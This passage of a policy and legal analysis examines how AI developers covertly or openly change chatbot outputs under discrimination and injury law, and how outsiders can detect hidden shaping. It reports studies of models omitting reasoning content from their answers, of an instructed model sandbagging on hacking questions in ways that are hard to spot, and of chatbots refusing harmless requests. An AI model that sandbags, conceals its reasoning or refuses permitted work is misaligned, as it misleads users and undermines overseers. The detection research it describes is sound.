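The main legal objection is that choosing a model because it selects more Black applicants is still a choice based on race. If courts accept that argument, plaintiffs will be able to use the developer's test records as evidence against it. Pauline Kim, a law professor who co-wrote *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, has argued elsewhere that existing law permits many such methods because they don't treat individual applicants differently by race. The Supreme Court has not decided the question for algorithms.

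There is also a practical disagreement about whether removing bias reduces accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* quotes the center's advocate Odette Williamson as saying that removing bias makes systems "more accurate, not less". This is true of the career gaps in the example, which made the model less accurate, but it isn't always true. If a variable does predict performance and also disadvantages one group, removing it reduces the disparity but makes the model less accurate.

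Upstart, an online lending company, faced this problem publicly. In 2020 it agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model, and the firm published a series of reports on its search for less discriminatory versions. Upstart and the firm eventually disagreed about whether one such version was accurate enough to use.

LinkedIn went further. In a 2019 paper, its engineers Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi described software that reorders the candidates a recruiter sees, so that the proportions of men and women near the top resemble those among all the qualified candidates. This method uses sex directly, so it is closer to what Congress banned in 1991, although it is unclear whether a search ranking counts as an employment test. LinkedIn nevertheless published the method in detail, though it didn't tell candidates when the software had moved them up or down. Meta has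 also publicly made a correction of this kind, under a settlement over how it delivered housing ads.

These companies had reason to fear the double bind but still disclosed a good deal. They are weak evidence about the industry, since a company that had successfully hidden a correction wouldn't appear among the examples.

### DALL-E 2 and Gemini

The best-known corrections for race and sex in generative AI involve images. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to its image generator DALL-E 2. When a user asked for a person, such as a "firefighter", without specifying race or gender, the system would now produce people who better reflected the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI said that in its own tests, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

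OpenAI didn't explain how the change worked, but users soon found evidence. When they entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", some of the signs read "black" or "female". The most likely explanation is that software rewrote the prompts by adding these words to the end, and the model rendered them as the sign's text.

OpenAI had therefore told users that a change existed and roughly which requests triggered it. It hadn't told them that it was adding words to their prompts, and it hadn't labeled the affected images. The next version, DALL-E 3, showed that OpenAI could disclose more. When outside developers used it through OpenAI's API, the system returned the rewritten prompt along with the picture.

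Google disclosed less at first, and explained how it had tuned its Gemini chatbot only after mistakes had made the tuning obvious. In February 2024, users posted pictures in which Gemini had depicted popes, Vikings, America's founders and German soldiers of the 1940s as people of various races and sexes. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, then explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He also said the model had become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests.

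Neither company's explanation mentioned legal risk. OpenAI said it wanted to reflect the world's population, and Raghavan said Google has users all over the world who may want to see a range of people. Companies don't always disclose legal motives, but the law gives little reason to suspect one here, because a user who asks for a picture of a Viking isn't applying for a job, a home or a loan.

Reputation is a more plausible motive. Image generators had already attracted criticism for stereotypes. In a comment to the FTC, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) cites a study of one generator that underrepresented some groups even relative to their actual share of the jobs depicted. A company may want to avoid that criticism whether or not anyone can sue. DALL-E 2 and Gemini are therefore good evidence that developers change how outputs represent race and sex and tell users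 only part of what they have done, but almost no evidence that liability is the reason.

### Colorado's first law and xAI's suit

A Colorado law applied much more directly to developers. Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required them to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that influence important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The term covered unlawful differences in both treatment and impact. Each violation could cost $20,000.

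Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI warns that whoever controls the dominant models can "quietly alter what counts as 'truth'". It argues that Colorado would force it to change Grok's answers to fit the state's views on racial justice, violating the First Amendment's protection against compelled speech. It also objects that the law is vague, regulates conduct outside Colorado and denies people equal protection.

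xAI uses Gemini's images as an example of how developers' "editorial choices" lead to different outputs. This is a rival's account, but it is notable that xAI attributes the images to Google's choices and not to legal pressure. Colorado's law didn't exist when Google released the feature.

On April 24, the Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side. It argued that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general, saying that such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

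Colorado can reasonably answer from the text that its 2024 definition covered only "unlawful" differences, so the state was asking developers to guard against discrimination that other laws already prohibited. The diversity exemption allowed companies to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, but did not require them to do so or to favor anyone in the final decision. A separate exemption covered companies testing their own systems for discrimination. The state's answer is weaker on disparate impact, because a developer unsure which disparities were unlawful might have changed its model to avoid all of them.

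But the 2024 law would have made it harder to hide such changes. As xAI complains, developers would have had to tell their business customers and the public how they evaluated and reduced the risk of discrimination, and report known or likely discrimination to the attorney general. Even if the law had led a developer to distort its model, as xAI feared, doing so secretly would have been hard to reconcile with these duties.

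The FTC has nonetheless argued that laws like Colorado's push companies toward concealed changes, and that federal law overrides them to the extent that they do. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law replied that the agency hadn't cited any documented case of a company deceiving users by trying to comply with civil rights or state AI law. Such cases may have occurred, since hidden changes are hard to document, but without one the agency's concern rests on a prediction. Colorado's 2024 law provides no example because it never took effect.

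### The law that replaced it

Polis signed the first Colorado law with reservations. In August 2025, Attorney General Philip Weiser called it "really problematic," and legislators postponed its effective date to June 30, 2026.

On April 27, 2026, federal magistrate judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement of Colorado's AI law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Weiser had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. Chung's order bars the state from penalizing violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling. According to PPC Land (2026), the order also covers any law that amends the original law.

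Legislators then repealed the original. Their replacement passed the state House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing anti-discrimination law instead. Its new duties are mostly about disclosure and apply to software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or government services.

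If the developer of the résumé-screening model retrains it to stop penalizing career gaps, the new law works as follows:

1. The developer must tell each employer using the model about the update within a reasonable time, if the update is likely to affect the outputs materially. Public release notes are enough if the developer also alerts each employer to them.
2. The developer must keep records, including a log of changes, for at least three years.
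3. The employer must tell applicants that it uses such software. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to describe the software's role in the decision and explain how to get more information, including the software's name and version.
4. The rejected applicant can ask for a correction of inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, for a person to reconsider the decision.

The employer would learn of the change and probably something about the rule behind it. The applicant would learn that software had influenced her rejection, but the law doesn't require anyone to tell her that the retraining had raised or lowered her score. Developers and employers may also withhold trade secrets, but they must say that they are withholding something.

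The law gives developers a financial reason to send these notices. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and the office must generally give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation. That requirement expires in 2030, and it doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations. A developer that deliberately concealed an update could therefore lose the chance to fix the violation without a penalty.

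Developers still face a double bind, because a log entry such as "retrained to reduce the gap between men and women" could support a man's claim that the developer favored women, or a woman's claim that it knew about the gap for months. The Colorado General Assembly specified that complying with the disclosure rules is no defense to a discrimination claim. It also divided responsibility between developers and employers according to relative fault, and voided most contracts that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. A developer that sells hiring software therefore can't escape this exposure through an indemnity of the kind Microsoft offers for copyright.

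Most conversations with chatbots fall outside the new law. It excludes software that answers questions or generates content in ordinary language, as long as nobody markets or sets it up for one of the covered decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use. This addresses much, but not necessarily all, of xAI's objection that Colorado would control what Grok tells the public. xAI says in its complaint that employers can use Grok to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to process applications. To rely on the exclusion, xAI would have to prohibit its customers from using Grok to make such decisions.

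Senate Bill 26-189 is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, a date Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave on November 20 in *A view from DC*. It is less certain that Colorado will be able to enforce the law then. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, that xAI's suit could delay it. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still on hold and the suit was continuing.

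The attorney general's office published draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. It said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this promise doesn't bind the state. The Chamber asked that companies get at least 12 months to comply after the rules are final. EPIC, a privacy group, joined other consumer advocates in asking for stronger rules.

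### *Mobley* and federal policy

Developers already face discrimination suits without a special AI law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. In 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants.

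In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, so the group could be very large. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they establish that a developer may have to hand over records about how its model ranks people, which makes a covert correction harder to hide.

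The age claim also shows that the double bind is weaker for some traits than for others. The 1991 ban on adjusting scores doesn't mention age, and the Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't stop employers from favoring older workers over younger ones. Under federal law, Workday could announce a correction in favor of applicants over 40 with much less risk than a correction by race or sex. If companies hide corrections because they fear disparate treatment claims, they should be noticeably more open about corrections for age, but nobody appears to have tested this.

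Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to stop enforcing it as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, decided in September to close its pending disparate impact cases. In December, the Justice Department repealed its rules applying the doctrine to organizations that receive federal money.

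None of this changed Title VII, so private claimants can still bring disparate impact suits over employment. But a developer now faces less risk of government action for leaving a disparity alone, and more for using race or sex to correct it. Some developers may respond by hiding their corrections. Stopping them would be cheaper and legally safer, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law expects federal pressure to lead developers to do so. Applicants wrongly rejected by the software would then have to bring their own lawsuits to find out why.

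## Personal injury claims and changes to chatbots' responses

In personal injury law, a claimant can sue a company for failing to disclose a danger. A developer that learns its chatbot is encouraging suicidal users and tells nobody may therefore be liable, even while it works on a fix. Under anti-discrimination law, by contrast, a developer that announces a correction may create evidence against itself.

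### What design claims and warning claims reward

Suppose a chatbot responds well when a user first mentions suicide, but its safeguards weaken after a hundred or so messages. A man in a long conversation gets dangerous encouragement and kills himself. His family can bring three kinds of claim.

In a negligence claim, the family would look for carelessness in how the developer designed, tested or released the chatbot. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety practices as strong evidence of carelessness. The family would therefore want to know whether other developers test their chatbots in long conversations.

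A design defect claim concerns the product more than the developer's conduct. In California, the family can argue that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Many other states use only a version of the second test, which Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* traces to a 1998 guide for judges from the American Law Institute.

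In a failure-to-warn claim, the family must show that the developer knew or should have known of the danger, that it didn't give an adequate warning, and that a warning would have made a difference. The last point is hard to prove when the user has died. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan notes that courts have eased this burden, for example by presuming that people heed adequate warnings.

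A developer can reduce its exposure to design claims by making the answers safer, even if it tells no one. It can reduce its exposure to warning claims by telling users about the danger without changing the answers, but a warning generally doesn't excuse a company that could reasonably have designed the danger out of its product.

Fixing a danger without announcing it protects an AI developer better than it would a carmaker, because the developer can replace a model for every user overnight without a recall. If the new model is safe, the developer has nothing left to warn users about. Failure-to-warn law therefore matters mainly between the discovery of a danger and the fix, and afterward for any danger that remains.

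It also requires the developer to disclose the danger rather than the change. "Safeguards may weaken in long conversations" is a useful warning even if the developer never mentions the filter it later adds. The change itself needs a warning only if it makes the product more dangerous, for example by loosening a rule.

### The duty to warn after a sale

A manufacturer may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers after selling them the product. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 guide, it must do so if a reasonable seller would, which depends on four conditions:

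- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- The seller can identify the people at risk, and they probably don't know about it.
- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the cost of the warning.

Not every state recognizes this duty, but a chatbot's developer would meet the second and third conditions more easily than most manufacturers. A company that sold a ladder ten years ago may not know who owns it now, but a chatbot's developer has its users' accounts and can show them a message at almost no cost. The duty may not even depend on a special rule about past sales, since the developer is still supplying the product each time the chatbot answers.

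A warning may not be enough either. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court described a drugmaker's duty as a continuum from a warning, to a stronger warning, to taking the drug off the market.

Some claimants want the developer to warn people other than the user. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits alleging that OpenAI was negligent because it didn't report the shooter to the authorities after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts recognize such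 a duty, developers will have to disclose more to the police, but not necessarily to their users.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots that play fictional people on the app Character.AI. That October, she sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. She alleged that they had designed the chatbots to seem human and to keep children talking, that the chatbots had drawn her son into sexual conversations, and that the defendants had failed to warn families of dangers they knew about.

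In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit continue, including the design and warning claims. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' words were speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling mattered to other developers because American courts had not settled whether software is a product, whereas a European Union directive says it is.

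Conway's distinction gives developers a reason to change features that users can see, such as age checks, pop-up messages and time limits. Around the day Garcia sued, Character.AI had already announced a pop-up directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line, a notice after an hour of use, and a clearer reminder that its characters weren't real people. It also said it had changed its models for minors to make sensitive content less likely. Users knew about this last change, but they knew little about the rule it followed and couldn't tell when it had affected an answer.

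In January 2026, Garcia, other families, Character.AI and Google told the courts they had agreed to settle. They did not publish the terms. No jury decided whether Character.AI had failed to warn anyone, and the public never saw the internal records that a trial might have revealed. Most viable injury claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

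The parents of Adam Raine, who sued OpenAI after his suicide in April 2025, make much more specific allegations about changes to a model's rules. In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, they bring claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft his suicide note.

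They blame these answers partly on three versions of OpenAI's rules:

| Date | What OpenAI's rules said | What the Raines allege |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | ChatGPT should refuse requests for "inappropriate content", including content that promotes or depicts self-harm | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| May 2024 | ChatGPT should let users feel heard, point them to help, and not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI dropped the refusal rule to keep users engaged |
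| February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content, but ChatGPT must not encourage or enable it and should take extra care | OpenAI weakened its safeguards again, two months before Adam died |

The text of OpenAI's rules doesn't fully support the Raines' account. The 2022 rule covered content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, not every discussion of suicide. The Raines' lawyers also say in one passage that the 2024 rules required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, and in another that the same rules eliminated refusals. OpenAI could have had a good reason to drop flat refusals, because a person in crisis may need more than "I can't answer that". But the instruction never to quit a conversation is harder to defend if OpenAI knew that its safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer.

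OpenAI had published all three sets of rules, disclosing both that they had changed and how they were worded, before the lawsuit brought them to public attention. But a parent was unlikely to read them, and Adam got no notice in ChatGPT that its rules on suicide had changed. The Raines could use the published rules against OpenAI. The evidence rule that keeps later repairs from a jury doesn't help OpenAI here, because the company made these changes before Adam died.

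The Raines' strongest allegation about secrecy is that OpenAI knew its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations and hid the danger. They infer this from a blog post OpenAI published the day they sued, which said it had "learned over time" about the problem. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages. If so, OpenAI could have identified him as at risk and warned him, though automated flags don't prove that any employee knew.

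OpenAI had disclosed some of this before the suit. Its August 7 system card for GPT-5 included results from a test that used multi-turn conversations. According to Edelson PC, GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, scored 73.5 percent on self-harm instructions in that test, compared with 100 percent on earlier tests that used single questions. Few users would have seen the result, published nearly four months after Adam's death, but the disclosure weakens the Raines' claim that OpenAI did not acknowledge the safety problems until they sued.

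In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, and said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing, "as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases" (quoted in Ramakrishnan). Publishing the scores gave OpenAI a defense, but it also let the Raines argue that perfect scores on single questions had created an illusion of safety.

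By December 2026, the case was part of a much larger dispute. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until they had a trial judge. California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among its cases. In July, lawyers for the families said the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). A related federal suit, which includes a failure-to-warn claim, is proceeding separately after a judge refused in April to halt it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on December 1, the San Francisco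 families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI would be held legally responsible.

### Whether strict liability would encourage disclosure

Legal scholars disagree about whether developers should be liable only for carelessness or for all the harm their models cause. The answer affects what developers would gain by investigating their models and publishing what they find.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, favors strict liability. He argues that negligence law doesn't cover harms that no known precaution would have prevented, and that injured people will struggle to prove that more testing would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can be careless. He found no case in which a developer had defended a model's dangerous behavior as impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and that defense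 gives them reason to test their models and keep records.

Ramakrishnan concedes that both negligence and strict liability lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing dangers, but he thinks strict liability could discourage them more. A developer that studies how its chatbot affects suicidal users may produce evidence that the chatbot causes harm. Under negligence, the study can also help the developer by showing that it was careful, but under strict liability, being careful is not a defense.

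Suppose, using invented figures, that a user is injured after the study and brings a $10 million claim. The user's chance of proving that the chatbot caused the injury is 30 percent without the study and 60 percent with it. The chance of proving that the developer was careless is 50 percent without the study, 40 percent if the developer acts on the results, and 80 percent if it ignores them. The table shows what the developer can expect to pay.

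| Developer's conduct | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| No study | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Study, followed by prompt action | $2.4 million | $6 million |
| Study, followed by no action | $4.8 million | $6 million |

A developer that acts on the study adds $0.9 million to its expected costs under negligence and $3 million under strict liability, so Ramakrishnan's argument holds. A developer that ignores the study adds $3.3 million under negligence, slightly more than under strict liability. Negligence therefore favors investigation by companies that intend to act on the results, but it gives a company that has ignored a warning more reason to hide it.

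Polinsky and Shavell took a more favorable view of strict liability, but they assumed that injured customers recover in full. In a suicide case, the family may be unable to prove that the chatbot caused the death, so the developer has a reason not to produce evidence about causation that could help them. The developer's knowledge would also still matter under strict liability, because a jury can award punitive damages for ignoring a known danger.

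The dispute is mostly about test results. Announcing a safer model reveals much less about what caused an earlier death than publishing a study of the old model does, so neither rule gives a developer a strong reason to hide an improvement.

### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

On September 2, 2025, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through an answer. It said the routing would apply regardless of which model the user had chosen.

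Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some of its answers had become colder and more cautious. Many were paying subscribers who preferred GPT-4o for its warmth. They found that a different model could reply after a single emotional remark, and complained that the conversation did not show the switch. Some inspected the data that ChatGPT sent to their browsers and found an unfamiliar model name containing the word "safety".

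Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system that could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system decided message by message, so the next answer could come from the user's chosen model again. Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

On October 3, OpenAI began sending sensitive parts of conversations to an updated version of GPT-5 Instant, a faster model trained to recognize distress. It again said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Later that month, it reported that about 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people.

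OpenAI clearly disclosed the change before users found it, but disclosed only part of the rule. A person who read about "acute distress" in early September wouldn't necessarily expect a switch after a sad remark about a pet, although the broader phrase "sensitive conversations" could cover it. OpenAI did not automatically tell users when the change had affected an answer. Naming the model on request helps only people who already suspect a switch, so the routing was covert at the third level.

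Anthropic disclosed more when it adopted a similar method for a different purpose. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, and said this was to prevent misuse. This fallback was separate from the hidden limits on AI development work that Anthropic abandoned after a day.

| Arrangement | Did users know it existed? | Did they know the rule? | Did they know when it applied? |
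|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's routing, September 2025 | Yes | Partly | Only if they asked |
| Fable 5's original limits on AI development work | Only from a long system card | Roughly | No |
| Fable 5's present fallback | Yes | Yes, by topic | Yes |

Anthropic shows a notice when a request triggers its safeguards, even though a hacker who sees it knows to reword the request. This arguably gives Anthropic more reason than OpenAI to be secretive. OpenAI had a different possible reason for leaving out a notice, since a message saying that ChatGPT has detected distress could embarrass or upset someone in crisis. A neutral label naming the model would avoid most of that problem. Turley's explanation did not address why OpenAI showed no such label.

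Fear of lawsuits is a weak explanation for the missing label, because even without one, OpenAI's records would show a claimant that it had detected the user's distress. A label might also help OpenAI prove that it had tried to protect the user. Commercial reasons explain the omission somewhat better, because GPT-4o's admirers disliked the switch and a label would have pointed it out to them each time. There is no direct evidence of either motive.

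Anthropic's stated reason doesn't rule out a legal one either. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a company could plausibly be liable to the victims if it releases a model without reasonable safeguards and a criminal uses it to write a destructive computer worm. Preventing misuse therefore also reduces the risk of a lawsuit, but that doesn't show that Anthropic acted for legal reasons.

### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

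The timing suggests that *Raine* influenced OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, on the day of the suit, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. OpenAI announced the routing a week later and parental controls within the month.

But OpenAI had begun some of this work earlier. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. On August 4, three weeks before the suit, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. GPT-5, released on August 7, included software that could choose between models during a conversation, so OpenAI had the basic tool for the routing before the Raines sued. Its tests of long conversations also gave it a reason to act that was unrelated to litigation.

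The effects of press attention are almost impossible to separate from those of the lawsuit. The New York Times published a long account of Adam's death on the day his parents sued, and journalists had been reporting on delusions among ChatGPT users for months. In a blog post that day, OpenAI said that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis had made it important to share more right away. This is some evidence that the suit and its publicity led OpenAI to announce its plans sooner, which is the opposite of what we would expect if liability pushed developers to change outputs covertly.

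Regulators were also involved by then. The day before the suit, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would hold them accountable for harm to children. In September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about its safeguards, and the FTC demanded information from OpenAI and several other companies about companion chatbots. The better-known state lawsuits came too late to explain the routing. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued that October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

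Character.AI announced its largest change in October 2025, while Garcia's suit was pending. It said it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and it cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons. That explanation may be incomplete, because a company being sued has reason not to name the lawsuit as its motive, but the press and regulatory pressures were real.

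Most likely, the lawsuits hastened changes that several pressures were already encouraging, and made the companies more eager to announce them. OpenAI was less cautious in public than one would expect of a company that feared litigation. On October 14, 2025, with *Raine* pending, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and would now relax the restrictions in most cases. Edelson PC cited the post in the amended complaint as evidence that OpenAI still valued engagement over safety.

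## How hidden shaping can be detected

Browser data exposed OpenAI's unlabeled routing, but developers rarely leave such a clear trace, and outsiders usually have to infer a change from a chatbot's answers. How much they can learn depends on their access. Anyone can question a chatbot, researchers can examine a model whose weights the developer has released, and courts and regulators can demand a company's internal records.

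### Matched prompts

A tester with no special access can send a chatbot pairs of prompts that differ in one feature, such as a name, a language or the user's apparent age. If the chatbot summarizes one senator's career but refuses to summarize another's, a rule about the second senator is one possible explanation. Users found the names in ChatGPT's filter in roughly this way.

A tester who swaps one senator's name for another's has to keep the rest of the prompt the same and match the facts about the two senators as closely as possible. If only the second senator faces a criminal charge, a difference between the answers may come from the model's general caution about crime. The tester can check this by adding a third politician who also faces a criminal charge.

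Some models also display their reasoning, which the tester can compare with the final answer. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that behave differently under different conditions, includes a study that gave a DeepSeek model 646 politically sensitive prompts. The study found sensitive content in the model's reasoning that its final answers omitted or reworded, with no notice to the user.

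Hidden shaping is much harder to detect from a single refusal. In another study in the survey, researchers instructed Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, to underperform on questions about hacking. Its refusal rate rose from 37 to 46 percent, but the refusals looked just like those from its safety training, so the instruction could be detected only from the higher rate.

### How many prompts a test needs

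Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a question that they answered a minute earlier. A tester therefore has to check whether a difference in refusal rates is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose a new instruction raises refusals on some topic from 10 to 15 percent. The tester compares two groups of n prompts, one from before the change and one from after it. She accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The standard formula gives

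n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80 percent power. The middle term measures random variation, and the divisor depends on the size of the rise. She needs about 680 prompts per group, or 1,360 in all, and will still miss the change one time in five. Detecting a rise from 10 to 30 percent would take only about 60 prompts per group, but detecting a rise from 10 to 11 percent would take about 14,700.

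The prompts must also be independent. Asking one question 680 times reveals very little about the topic beyond that question. A matched test often needs fewer prompts, because each question appears in both groups and the differences between easy and sensitive questions largely cancel out.

Rare triggers are much harder to find. Anthropic estimated that Claude Fable 5's original hidden limits affected 0.03 percent of traffic. At that rate, a tester would need to send about 10,000 typical requests to have a 95 percent chance of hitting the limits once, and she probably wouldn't notice, because the answer would be only somewhat worse than usual. A tester who already suspects a particular topic needs far fewer prompts. If a chatbot never discusses a certain person, for example, a handful of prompts with that person's name will show it.

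Software that looks for suspicious answers has the same difficulty. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested ways of detecting hidden intentions in models' answers and found that methods that looked strong in controlled conditions collapsed in more open ones. More capable models did not close the gap. Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when shaped answers are rare. If a developer has covertly shaped 10 of 10,000 answers, a detector that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will produce about 500 false alarms. Fewer than 2 in 100 flagged answers will be ones the developer shaped.

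Testing many names at once also produces false alarms. If a journalist checks 1,000 names at the 5 percent level and the chatbot treats them all alike, about 50 will look suspicious by chance. She can require stronger evidence for each name, but in the earlier example that would raise the number of prompts per group from 680 to about 2,100. She could instead retest only the suspicious names with new prompts, which takes fewer prompts overall and should leave only two or three false alarms.

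### Comparing the app with the API

The same model may be available through a company's own app and its API. If the two give different answers, the cause may be in the software or instructions around the model. Comparing answers from the app and the API showed that ChatGPT's name filter was in the app.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond in conversations that may feed delusions, found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. The harmful behaviors that the researchers tracked were also nearly twice as intense on average through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was much smaller, and the app did worse.

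The GPT-4o result is what one would expect if OpenAI had put extra safeguards in its app, where most vulnerable users are. It also suggests a risk in relying on API tests for a lawsuit or safety report, because they may not show what a user of the app would have seen.

But apps and APIs also differ on subjects that nobody would sue over. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared them on nine standard tests and found that every system was less accurate on average in its app, with an average gap of 3.4 percent. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the gap reached 19 percent on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. A tester who finds a gap on a legally sensitive topic should therefore also measure the gap on harmless topics, and suspect hidden shaping only if the gap on the sensitive topic is clearly larger.

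The differences between models' API and website answers don't run in a consistent direction. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly asked models to score a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it about 75 through the API and 72 on the website. In a later round, the API still gave 75, but the website's scores had fallen to nearly zero, although the model's name had not changed. Gemini 3 Pro scored the claim higher on the website, averaging 36 against 15 through the API. The Grok result is good evidence that the website changed between the two rounds, but xAI could have made the change to improve accuracy, or it could have been a side effect of something else.

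### Testing for changes over time

A tester can also ask one product the same questions every week and look for sudden changes in the answers. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman that does this for more than 400 social issues. They tracked refusals by GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's separate moderation tool, and DeepSeek in both English and Chinese. They found that the system could detect changes in company policy, including some the companies had not announced.

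AI Watchman can only find changes on the issues in its list. A more general method asks whether anything about a model's answers has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem, in which the tester has two piles of text and wants to know whether they came from the same source. Their test works as follows:

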